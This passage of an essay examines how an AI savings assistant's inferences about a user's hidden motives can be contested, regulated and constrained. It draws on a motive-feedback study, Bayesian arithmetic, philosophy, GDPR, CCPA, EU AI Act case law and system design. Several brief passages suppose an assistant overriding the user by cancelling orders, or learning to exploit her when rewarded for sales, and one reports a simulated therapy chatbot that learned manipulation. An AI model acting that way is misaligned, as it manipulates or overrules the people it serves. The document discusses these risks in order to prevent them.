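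Six weeks after the sessions, the researchers repeated the measurements. They counted a student's goal and motive as matching if both were high or both were very low.

- **Power.** Matches became somewhat more common in both treated groups and less common in the control group. Neither treated group's increase was statistically clear on its own, but the three groups differed significantly by the end.
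- **Achievement.** The share of students with a match fell by about 24 percentage points in the group that received only feedback. It rose in the group that also did the exercises, though not by a statistically clear amount, and hardly changed in the control group.
- **Affiliation.** The treatment had no clear effect.

A finer measure of the distance between goals and motives showed no clear overall benefit. Symptoms of depression fell in the treated groups, but the difference from the control group was borderline, and happiness and life satisfaction didn't improve measurably. The control group had no session, so the attention the treated groups received could explain some of the difference. Individual story scores were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.44 between scores taken nine weeks apart, so some students probably gained or lost a match by chance.

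The trial is modest evidence that people can use information about their motives, but it also gives a reason to be careful about providing that information without help. If Mara's assistant only told her that she shops for comfort, she might feel caught out and change nothing. The assistant could instead help her find comfort in something that doesn't reduce her deposit, such as calling a friend on the way home. That would respect both her savings goal and her wish for comfort, if comfort is really why she shops.

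Even careful scoring didn't guarantee accurate feedback. After the study, the coder did more training and rescored all the stories. Two students whose scores were close to the cut-off between high and low changed category, so some of their original feedback had been wrong. Roch and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The students' profiles had listed each motive only as high or low, so they had little chance of finding the mistake themselves.

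## Contesting an inference about one's own motives

A user who finds a mistake in her gap model may still be unable to correct it. If the assistant has recorded the wrong employer for Mara, she can tell it, and it has good reason to accept her correction. If it wrongly concludes that she shops for comfort, she can deny it, but people who shop for comfort without realising it would deny it too.

### What a denial is worth

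Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a denial should change the system's estimate. Suppose that the system gives a statement about Mara a probability of 0.60 before asking her about it. If *a* is the share of people who would deny the statement when it is true of them, and *b* is the share who would deny it when it is false, the probability after a denial is:

0.60*a* / (0.60*a* + 0.40*b*)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to an inference about a user, and the user denies it. If the inference is about an ordinary fact, such as owning a car, perhaps 20% of the people it fits would deny it, out of carelessness or a wish for privacy, as would 95% of the people it doesn't fit. The denial then lowers the probability to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.38) = 0.24. For an unacknowledged motive, the two shares might be 90% and 95%, and the denial lowers the probability only to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.38) ≈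 0.59.

| Statement | Denied by those it fits | Denied by those it doesn't fit | Probability after a denial | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | 20% | 95% | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Motive that half of those who have it know about | 55% | 95% | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Unacknowledged motive | 90% | 95% | 0.59 | 0.75 |

These percentages are invented, and an operator would struggle to find the real ones because it can't tell who has a motive they would deny. It has to assume a figure, and when it classes a motive as unacknowledged, it decides in advance that the user's answer will hardly count. If half of the people with the motive knew about it and answered as they would about a car, Mara's denial should bring the estimate below 0.5.

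A system also cannot validly treat a denial as resistance and agreement as a confession, because the two answers cannot both raise its estimate that the user has the motive. A denial raises the estimate only if people with the motive deny it more often than people without it, and in that case agreement must lower it. If 98% of people with the motive and 95% of people without it denied having it, a denial would raise the estimate slightly, to 0.61, and agreement would lower it to 0.38.

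Mara can make a stronger case by giving a reason that someone can check. She might point out that she orders just as much on free evenings after easy days. If such a record had a 20% chance of arising when comfort is the motive and a 70% chance when it isn't, the estimated probability that comfort is her motive would fall from 0.60 to 0.30, a drop that her word alone could not have produced.

### Whether people have authority over their own motives

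Philosophers call the special standing of people's statements about their own minds *first-person authority*. If a man says he is thinking about lunch, it would be odd to ask for his evidence, though it would be reasonable to ask if he said the same of his neighbour. Donald Davidson argued in *First Person Authority* (1984) that listeners must presume a speaker knows what he believes, because otherwise they couldn't interpret his words. Richard Moran gives a different reason in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). People often settle what they intend by making up their minds, so someone who has just decided to save for a flat needn't observe herself to know that she intends to.

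Peter Carruthers is much more sceptical. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people learn about most of their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to interpret others. They have more evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and bodily feelings, but they can misread it. Quassim Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes it is raining, from knowledge of one's character or of why one wants something, which usually takes evidence and effort.

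In Mara's case, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. When she says "I intend to save for a flat", she is reporting a decision over which she has strong authority. "I don't buy blankets for comfort" is a claim about what causes her behaviour, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were confidently wrong about a cause of their own behaviour. But participants in Morris and colleagues' study knew how they weighed their options better than observers who had seen every choice. An assistant should therefore treat Mara's account of her motives as good but fallible evidence, and defer to her much more on what she values and what it may do with the entry.

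A system that discounts her denial may also wrong her as a knower, a kind of wrong Miranda Fricker describes in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In *testimonial injustice*, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. Fricker's central example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black. She also describes a pre-emptive form, in which prejudice discredits someone's account in advance, so nobody asks for it.

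Giving Mara's denial little weight isn't automatically an injustice in this sense. If 90% of people with the motive denied it, the low weight would be accurate. The charge of injustice is much stronger if the weight rests on a stereotype. A system that assumed tired women shop emotionally, and so discounted Mara's denial more than a man's, would fit Fricker's description closely. An operator that has never measured how often people deny a motive can't show that its discount has a better basis than a stereotype.

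Basu and Schroeder argue in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) that a belief can itself wrong someone. In their example, a person who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception smelling of wine that someone else spilled, and their spouse concludes that they have been drinking. The spouse has good evidence, yet the person seems to have a legitimate complaint. It is doubtful whether a database entry counts as a belief, but the operator is still responsible for storing it and acting on it.

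Believing every denial would have drawbacks too. A man who insists that his gambling is under control may especially need a warning. But an operator can keep some doubt about his answer without acting against his wishes, so what it does next need not depend on who is right about his motive.

### Four things a user can still contest

Mara can challenge an entry without knowing her own motive:

| What she contests | What she might say | What would settle it |
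|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The blanket was a present for my sister | The delivery address or the gift message |
| Confidence | How often are your 0.7s right? | The operator's test results for similar entries |
| Storage | You don't need this to run my savings plan | Whether the plan works as well without it |
| Use | Don't time offers by this, even if it's true | Her decision, if she has a veto |

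Challenging a piece of evidence works only if the system also revises everything it inferred from it. The general user model, for example, merges old propositions into new ones, so deleting the blanket's receipt would achieve little if "Mara seeks comfort by shopping after late shifts" stayed in the model at the same confidence.

If Mara challenges the confidence, the operator has to justify it, because only the operator can test the system across many users. If the operator has never run such a test, Mara can reject the 0.7 without offering an explanation of her own.

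After a user deletes an inference, the system can draw it again from next week's receipts. To prevent this, the operator has to keep a record of the forbidden inference, but a note reading "do not infer comfort shopping" reveals nearly as much as the original entry. A broader instruction, such as "draw no conclusions about why I shop", would reveal less.

### Vetoing a use without disproving the inference

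Mara may want the operator not to use the entry, whether or not it is true. If she had to disprove it first, the inferences that are hardest to check would also be the hardest to challenge.

Disproving an inference can also require a person to reveal more private information than the inference did. Suppose a system infers from an employee's reading about other cities that she is bored with her job. To correct it, she would have to reveal that she plans to leave her husband. And a true inference can harm someone more than a false one, so the right to object shouldn't depend on the inference being false.

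*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses the principle that someone who waives her right to privacy over some information also waives it over anything inferred from that information. This would undercut such a veto, because Mara handed over her receipts and so would have no privacy complaint about the entry. The principle has some plausibility, since a friend who sees her parcels can't help drawing conclusions. But she shared the receipts to track her spending, and she couldn't have taken into account a conclusion she had no idea they supported. The principle also concerns only privacy, so even if it were true, the operator could still wrong her by using the entry to sell her things she will regret buying.

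A veto is harder to defend when it would harm other people. A customer whom a bank suspects of fraud should be able to challenge the evidence and have a person review the decision, but his objection alone can't stop the bank from acting. Mara's veto mainly affects her and the operator. If she vetoes a use that would have helped her, she can allow it again.

Mara should be able to forbid the operator to time offers for the hours when she is most likely to give in, whatever data it relies on. A veto over the label "comfort" is not enough, because an operator that deleted the label could still send offers at 22:40. It needs only her shift times for that.

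The veto could also become evidence against her. Suppose half of the users with a motive veto its use, compared with a quarter of those without it. A veto would then raise the estimate from 0.60 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, so the operator should not learn from vetoes. Keeping such uses off until the user turns them on would be better still, because people with something to hide wouldn't have to identify themselves by objecting.

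### Seeing and correcting an inference under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people some of these powers. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that GDPR rights work less well for inferences than for other data, and they call inferences "economy class" personal data.

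Mara might never learn that the entry exists. A company must tell people about data it collects from them or obtains from someone else. But the inference doesn't exist yet when the company collects the receipts and, as Wachter and Mittelstadt point out, a company that draws an inference itself hasn't obtained it from someone else. So Mara has to use her right of access under Article 15 to request a copy of her personal data.

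The Court of Justice of the EU has gradually made it clearer that this right covers inferences. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see an official's legal analysis of their cases, and the Court held that the facts about them in the document were personal data but the analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's failed exam were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, it held that personal data includes the results of processing, such as an assessment of someone's solvency, and that people must receive a faithful copy of their data. Mara can therefore probably get the entry itself, although companies can still invoke trade secrets and other people's rights.

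Article 16 lets people rectify inaccurate data, but an inference is harder to correct than a date of birth. Wachter and Mittelstadt note that nobody can check a label such as "high-risk borrower" against a record. European data-protection authorities have said that the right extends to such assessments, and that a patient could add information to a profile predicting heart disease. But *Nowak* suggests a narrow idea of accuracy. The Court said that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if they failed to record what the examiner thought. By that standard, "seeking comfort, 0.7" could be an accurate record of the system's estimate even if comfort has nothing to do with Mara's shopping.

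She could still correct the facts behind the entry and add a statement that late evening is her only free time. Article 18 also lets her demand that the company restrict its use of the data while it checks their accuracy. It is unclear how long the restriction should last when nobody can verify the motive.

The GDPR gives stricter protection to inferences about certain topics. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the Court held that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly get the same protection as openly sensitive data. An entry saying that Mara shops to relieve distress might therefore count as health data. The GDPR's list of sensitive categories does not include loneliness, ambition or a wish for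 comfort, however intimate they are.

### Objecting to a use and challenging a decision

Article 21 comes closest to letting Mara block the use of an inference without disproving it. If she objects to the use of her data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, the operator must stop, even if the entry is true. If she objects to other uses that the operator bases on its "legitimate interests", it must stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. But if the operator claims that it needs the data to fulfil its contract with her, she can object only to direct marketing. It may also argue that a shopping suggestion from her own assistant is part of the service and not marketing.

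In a pending case, a man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its register of baptisms, though nobody claims the data are false. The diocese only crossed out his details, which stayed legible. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports the advice that Advocate General Laila Medina gave the Court on 1 October 2026. In her view, a person who objects to continued use of their data may seek erasure unless the Church can show compelling grounds that override that person's rights. Her opinion isn't binding, but if the Court follows it, Mara would have a stronger argument that she can object to an entry without disputing its truth.

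Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can contest it and have a human review it. Refusing a mortgage would qualify. Offering someone a blanket usually would not, although the data-protection authorities' guidance says that targeted adverts can qualify in some cases, for example if they exploit a known vulnerability. In its *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An operator that sold lenders a score for Mara's comfort shopping might therefore come under Article 22 even if it did not itself refuse her a loan.

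People also have a right to an explanation they can use. In case C-203/22 (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in intelligible terms, which of her data had been used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

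If a lender told Mara that her score would have been acceptable without three of her late orders, she could check those orders and see that one was a present for her sister. But the right to such an explanation applies only to automated decisions significant enough to fall under Article 22, so it doesn't require an operator to explain every entry it uses to time an offer.

### A right to reasonable inferences

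Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the law gives people more control over the data that go into an assessment than over the assessment itself. They propose a *right to reasonable inferences*, which would apply to inferences that threaten privacy or reputation, and to hard-to-verify ones that companies use in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify three things. For a lender that wanted to infer comfort shopping, they would be:

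- **The data.** The lender would have to explain why receipts from a savings assistant are an acceptable basis for judging someone's emotional needs.
- **The relevance.** It would have to explain why comfort shopping matters for a mortgage when it already knows her income, debts and repayments.
- **The reliability.** It would have to show that its data and methods are accurate. The earlier distress-shopping detector would struggle here, since only about 15% of its flags were right.

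People could then challenge inferences that failed these requirements. This would reduce the denial problem, because the company would have to defend its method and Mara wouldn't have to prove anything about her inner life. But she couldn't veto an inference that passed. Better detectors would meet the third requirement more easily, so her protection would depend increasingly on what regulators and courts considered acceptable and relevant, and people disagree about that. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the proposal would also have to be balanced against trade secrets and the freedom to run a business.

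### Inferences under California law

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences more explicitly than the GDPR. It defines personal information to include inferences used to profile a consumer's preferences, psychological trends, predispositions or attitudes. In a 2022 opinion, California's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose these inferences on request even if it generated them itself, although it needn't reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. Mara would have a clear right to see her entry if she lived in California and the operator was large enough for the law to apply.

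She could also ask for a correction, but she would face the same problem with denial. Under the state's regulations, businesses must consider all the circumstances. A consumer's word may be enough if the business is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it. But the business is the source of an inferred motive, and it can produce records of eleven late orders as support. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which may not include conclusions it drew itself.

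California gives people less control over how their data is used than Article 21 does. Mara could stop the operator from selling her entry or sharing it for advertising based on her activity across companies' services. She could also limit some uses of sensitive information, such as health data. But she would have no general right to stop the operator from using an inferred wish for comfort in its own adverts. From January 2027, new rules on automated decisions will give people rights to information and, with exceptions, an opt-out for significant decisions, which include loans but not advertising.

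### How far the EU's proposed changes have got

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but none had become law by late November 2026. The Council, which represents member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported on 24 November that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The privacy group noyb had analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* of the Parliament's members, so the final text could still change considerably.

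The right of access is one point in dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute that applied proposed changes to this right to earlier court cases. In one case, Uber drivers used the right to find out how automated systems affected their work, and an Amsterdam court upheld claims by drivers in 2023. Under the changes, a company could resist such a request by arguing that the worker's real purpose was to gather evidence for an employment dispute.

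The Council's version seems narrower. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a company could treat a request as excessive if it could show "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. If Mara asked for her entry to challenge a refused mortgage, the Commission's approach might give the operator an excuse to refuse, but her request wouldn't fit that example of abuse.

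The study also found that the Commission's proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify, because a company could call them necessary even if a human could have made them. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a Council compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the removal.

Accounts differ on whether the October position would change the definition of personal data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, relaying noyb's criticism, reports that the Council wants to narrow it. Lewis Silkin writes that the definition would stay the same and that a new article would cover data in which a code replaces a person's name. Such data could be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. Mara's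 operator knows who she is, so her entry would remain personal data for the operator, but she might lose her rights against an advertiser that received it under a code.

The most important change for inferred motives may be a new Article 88bis. According to The Paypers, it would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data with AI, so they wouldn't need consent. The Council's text mentions the Article 21 right to object, which critics say would apply anyway. On that reading, the operator could infer Mara's motives until she objected, and she can't object to an inference she doesn't know about.

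## Legal and technical limits on how inferred motives may be used

A user may agree to profiling because of the same motive that the profile records. For example, Mara might tick a box for personalised offers at 23:10 simply because she has to tick it to buy a blanket. In a case about a compulsive gambler, English courts have had to decide whether this kind of agreement is valid.

### When compulsion lies behind a yes

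The man, called RTM in court to protect his identity, sued the two companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG). Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025) summarises his argument that profiling and direct marketing had fuelled his harmful gambling and that he had not consented to either. The claim covers his gambling from 2017 to the end of 2018 or the start of 2019, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025).

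According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), RTM chose "accept and close" on a cookie banner when he activated his account in April 2017. SBG recorded that he opted in to marketing that July, and began sending it two days later. Its records show that in April 2018 he ticked boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted new terms and a privacy notice, then kept his marketing preferences. He remembered none of this, and thought he would have ticked the boxes only to make them go away. SBG built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, much as Mara's assistant uses her receipts.

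In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour in the High Court. She thought SBG needed his genuine agreement or, failing that, a fully autonomous decision to consent without looking into the details. She accepted that he had wanted the marketing, and perhaps even craved it, but found he had not agreed freely enough because his agreement came from the same craving as his gambling. She thought a company relying on consent should bear the risk that even a good process will sometimes fail with a problem gambler.

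The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed her decision on 21 April 2026. It held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box, not a state of mind. A company must still show that the person gave consent freely and that it was specific, informed and unambiguous. But courts should assess this from what the two sides communicated and the general structure of their relationship. Neither the person's vulnerability nor the company's knowledge of it affects whether the person consented.

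The ruling on the company's knowledge went further than SBG had asked. Both SBG and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, had accepted that consent might fail if a company knew or should have known about a customer's gambling problem. Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the lead judgment, rejected this because a court would then have to examine the company's state of mind as well as the customer's, and the company might have to prove that the customer's judgement was not impaired or that it had no reason to know.

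Warby objected to the High Court's test mainly because no company could be sure of meeting it. A customer might tick a box at gunpoint, and the company would have no way to find out. He also couldn't identify how much impairment would invalidate consent, and pointed out that the law normally holds adults with legal capacity to their unwise decisions. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that a subjective test would require companies to make considerable efforts to enquire into people's states of mind. Such a test could therefore give every shop a legal reason to build a gap model, and to question the consent of people it had wrongly flagged.

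The objective test avoids this but leaves compulsive users exposed, because consent to marketing still counts when it comes from a craving that the marketing feeds. The High Court's approach would have put this risk on the company, which earns money from the marketing and designs the consent process. A company could reduce the risk without investigating anyone, such as by never asking for marketing consent while a customer is trying to place a bet. This rule would not have removed the legal uncertainty that troubled Warby, but it weakens the argument that protecting vulnerable users requires profiling them.

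The objective test still gives Mara some protection, because it depends on what the operator told her. The judgment discusses an earlier case in which people who signed up for a pro-Brexit newsletter had not validly agreed to receive insurance marketing. Similarly, if Mara agrees to receive help with her spending, she has not agreed to let the operator time adverts by her emotional needs. But many companies may ignore even these requirements. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites breach the GDPR.

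### When a company should have known

The company's knowledge has no bearing on consent, but Warby suggested two other ways a customer's vulnerability could matter. If a customer tells the company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, their agreement might not be "unambiguous". If the company knew or should have known that something had compromised the customer's ability to choose, its use of their data might not be "fair", which the GDPR requires even when consent is valid. These remarks aren't binding because RTM had not made either argument.

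The Information Commissioner changed its guidance on 4 August 2026 to reflect the ruling. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent*, consent can be valid under the updated guidance despite a known vulnerability, but using the data may still be unfair. SBG had conceded that a gambling company can't rely on its "legitimate interests" to market to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks signs of a problem in a customer's behaviour could be enough for a fairness claim, and warns companies that detect such signs against doing nothing.

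It is unclear what a company "should have known" when its evidence is only statistical. Most of the people the earlier detector flagged for distress shopping were not distressed, so a flag does not prove that Mara is. But the operator could stop sending soothing offers to everyone it flagged, and the people it had misjudged would lose little. It would be reasonable to require less certainty for withholding these offers than for refusing to serve someone. Even so, a fairness rule could recreate some of the pressure to investigate customers that the Court of Appeal wanted to avoid, since a company that doesn't investigate may later have to explain why.

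The courts do not appear to have settled the fairness question. The Court of Appeal concluded that the case must return to the High Court, which had not decided RTM's claims of unfair processing. Sheldon (2026) notes that the High Court also has to consider whether RTM's gambling data belonged to the GDPR's sensitive categories. On 28 September, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal "in part", according to *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The issues he raised include when the Court of Appeal may send a case back to a different judge and whether consent has a subjective element, so the objective test may not be final.

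Gamblers and their families have also sued for negligence, so far with little success. 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in "Landmark" Gambling Dispute* describes the failed appeal of a Betfair customer who alleged that the company knew, or ought to have known, that he was a problem gambler. On 13 November 2026, the High Court dismissed a claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in 2021. Barrister Magazine's *High Court narrows gambling-operator duty* reports that the judge left open the possibility of liability where an operator is on notice of a recognised gambling disorder, or where a customer's behaviour shows a total lack of control. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports a lawyer's view that the ruling narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a disorder.

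The Ashton judgment also recognised that a company may owe a duty if it agrees to a customer's request for self-exclusion and then fails to carry it out. Mara made a similar request on Sunday when she asked to be made to wait until morning. A claim by Mara would still be much harder, because the judge was considering psychiatric injury, not regretted purchases.

### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

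The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI whether or not the user agreed to them. Two of these bans, in force since February 2025, come close to the exploitation of unacknowledged motives. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. If Mara lived in the EU and her operator used AI to send soothing offers after late shifts, a regulator would have to establish every element of at least one ban:

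| Ban | What the regulator must establish | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable: she sees the offer, but not why it arrived at that hour |
| (a) | The aim or effect of materially distorting her behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful: she is tired, but knows the price and her savings |
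| (a) | A decision she would not otherwise have made | Likely for some orders |
| (b) | Exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Probably not, if she is only tired and wants comfort |
| (b) | The aim or effect of materially distorting her behaviour | Arguable, if the offers prompt purchases she would regret |
| Both | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely for one £35 blanket, but plausible for mounting debt |

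The second ban protects people by category, not by the individual weaknesses that a gap model finds. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission says that loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting someone's loneliness may still fall under the first ban. The same would probably apply to comfort shopping, however precisely the operator had identified it.

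The case would be stronger if Mara had several overdue loans and the operator used that fact to sell her expensive credit after bad shifts. Her debts could count as a specific economic situation, and another loan could seriously harm her. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that the operator intended the harm. The Commission also considers that the first ban can cover manipulative techniques a system learned without anyone intending it, as the simulated therapy chatbot did.

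The bans are harder to apply to small losses spread over many users. If 100,000 people each spent £50 on things they regretted, the total would be £5 million, but perhaps none of them would have suffered significant harm. Losses are easier to add up under the first ban, which refers to harm to a group as well as to individuals, than under the second, which refers only to harm to a person. Under the Act's recitals, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

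A regulator can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To prove that the offers changed people's decisions, the regulator could ask for the results of the operator's marketing tests, which often compare users who received an offer with similar users who didn't. Mara could complain to the regulator, but the Act doesn't give her a right to compensation. The bans also don't cover an operator that infers her motive and only stores it.

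### Limits on adverts

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, has a narrower rule that is easier to apply. Online platforms may not show adverts based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Nobody has to prove manipulation or harm, and the user's consent doesn't lift the ban. In 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by their group membership, which could have revealed sensitive facts about them. It made the change after civil-society groups complained and the Commission asked questions.

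Whether the rule covers Mara depends partly on how the operator describes her, since distress may count as health data but a wish for comfort probably doesn't. The operator could make her the same late-night offer under either description. A rule based on categories of data protects people from some intimate profiling, but it does little to limit when operators make their offers.

The rule also applies only to *online platforms*, which store users' content and make it available to the public. A social network or a marketplace with outside sellers qualifies, but a private conversation with an assistant probably doesn't. If the assistant bought advertising space on a social network, the network would have to follow the rule, even if the assistant's own suggestions fell outside it.

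The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. In a review of EU consumer law published in 2024, it identified targeting based on personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states as a concern. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a legislative proposal for the last quarter of that year. The Council and the Parliament would then have to agree on a text, so the Act does not yet protect users. Existing law against unfair commercial practices applies to shops and assistants as well as platforms, but a regulator would have to show that the practice was likely to distort consumers' decisions.

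### A duty of loyalty

Some American legal scholars would regulate the operator's relationship with the user instead of listing forbidden techniques. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compares companies that hold personal data with doctors and lawyers. People have to trust these professionals with information that could be used against them, so the law requires care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin proposes similar but more limited duties for digital companies. They could still earn money from data, but not by betraying the trust that led people to share it.

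In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose that companies should not process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under such a rule, an assistant that Mara uses for saving could not earn commissions by timing offers for when she is least able to resist them, even if she had agreed to it by ticking a box. To show a breach, she could point to the conflict between the operator's promise to help her save and its use of her data. She wouldn't need to prove that the blanket caused significant harm or that her motive belonged to a protected category.

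Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that advertising companies can be loyal in this way. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they point out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. They also argue that the comparison with doctors fails, because a doctor doesn't earn most of her income by helping others market products to her patients. In their view, a loyalty rule could distract lawmakers from reforms that would change the business model or reduce the companies' power.

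Balkin replies in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would earn shareholders more. A duty to users would be another legal limit on how a company may seek profit. This resolves the conflict between duties better than it resolves the practical problem that a company dependent on advertising would still have a strong incentive to interpret loyalty as loosely as the courts allowed.

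A duty of loyalty could also encourage the operator to override a user's choices. If the operator must serve Mara's best interests, it might decide that loyalty requires it to cancel her blanket, or it might build a more detailed gap model to find out what those interests are. Richards and Hartzog suggest supporting the broad duty with specific rules, which would help make it more predictable. For assistants, one such rule could be that loyalty never permits the operator to secretly act against a user's clear instruction.

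### Limits built into the system

Legal duties are easier to enforce when the system's design also makes misuse difficult. An operator can limit whether it forms an inference, which parts of the system can use it, how long it lasts and where it is stored. How much each design reduces the three risks depends on what else the operator keeps:

| Design | Exploitation | Profiling | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
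| Not forming the inference | A little | A lot | Somewhat |
| Separating it from sales | A lot | A little | Hardly at all |
| Deleting it after a set period | A little | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Keeping it on the user's device | A little | A lot | Hardly at all |

An operator can avoid inferring motives by recording only purchases, dates and goals the user has stated, and by filtering out any entry about why she acts. Nobody can then steal or buy a record of her motives. The assistant could still offer to hold Mara's late orders, but its advice would be less personal without a record of whether she wanted comfort or had no other free time. It might suggest a shopping list in either case, even though a call to a friend would help if she wanted comfort.

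This design protects her much less against exploitation unless the operator also limits the data that reveal when she is likely to give in. Removing shift times and the hour of each purchase from the sales system would eliminate most of the advantage of targeting her after a late shift.

An auditor can search the operator's database for forbidden entries, but a sales system may have learned the same pattern without storing it as an entry. The auditor should also test what the system does. Suppose a test account has 40 free hours a week, three of them after late shifts, and receives ten offers. If the offers were spread independently and at random over those hours, the chance of five or more arriving after a late shift would be about 1 in 2,300. Such a result would be strong evidence that the timing wasn't random, but the shop might advertise to everyone late in the evening. A second account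 with the same free hours and no late shifts would help rule that out.

An operator can separate inferences from sales by letting the assistant use the gap model to help Mara while blocking the system that chooses offers from accessing it. The separation has to include training, because an assistant rewarded for purchases may learn to exploit her without sending her gap model to anyone. The sales system could also infer when she was tempted from ordinary logs, such as a record that the assistant offered to hold an order until morning.

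The user gives up some recommendations she might have liked, and the operator may charge her to replace the lost income. The operator still holds an intimate profile, and the assistant can still use it to overrule her. An auditor with internal access could test the separation by replacing Mara's gap model with another user's and checking whether the offers change. A change would mean the separation has failed. If the offers stay the same, the auditor would still need to inspect the access logs and the training objective, because the swap wouldn't reveal a pattern the sales system had learned from other data.

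Deleting inferences after a set period limits how much a leak can expose. An operator that adds ten inferences about Mara each month will usually hold about ten if it deletes each one after a month, but will have 1,200 after ten years if it never deletes any. Deletion also makes the assistant less likely to overrule her because of a motive she no longer has. But it does little to prevent the exploitation of an impulse, because recent data are often the most useful for that.

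A system that only gives old entries less weight, as the general user model does, hasn't deleted them. Deleting the entries also achieves little if the operator keeps the receipts. If the operator deletes the receipts too, the assistant may miss patterns that take a long time to appear, such as overspending every winter. An auditor can plant a distinctive false entry in a test account and look for it in databases and backups after the deadline. It is much harder to check whether a model trained on the entry still reflects it.

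When the gap model stays on Mara's phone, the operator has no central collection that thieves could steal or a lender could buy. But the phone may run a weaker model, the record may disappear if she loses it, and someone who can unlock the phone may be able to read the record. The operator would also find it harder to test the model's confidence scores against users' answers.

Storing the gap model on the device doesn't prevent exploitation, because the operator can send software that uses the model there to time offers. Even a request for an offer at 22:40 would reveal something about Mara to the server. Independent researchers can record what a test phone sends, but encryption may hide the contents, so they would also need to inspect the software. Some designs allow stronger checks when a phone uses a larger model on a server. In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, in which a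 phone sends data to a server only after verifying that the server runs software listed in a public log. Researchers can examine that software, but most users lack the expertise to do so.

Since none of these designs does much to prevent an override, the operator also needs to restrict what the assistant can do. The operator could let the assistant suggest a delay but require Mara's permission before the assistant changes or cancels an order. An outsider could check this by placing test orders and comparing them with what the shop receives. The restriction would also stop the assistant from holding a transfer to a scammer, so Mara might want to authorise in advance a short delay for unusually large payments.
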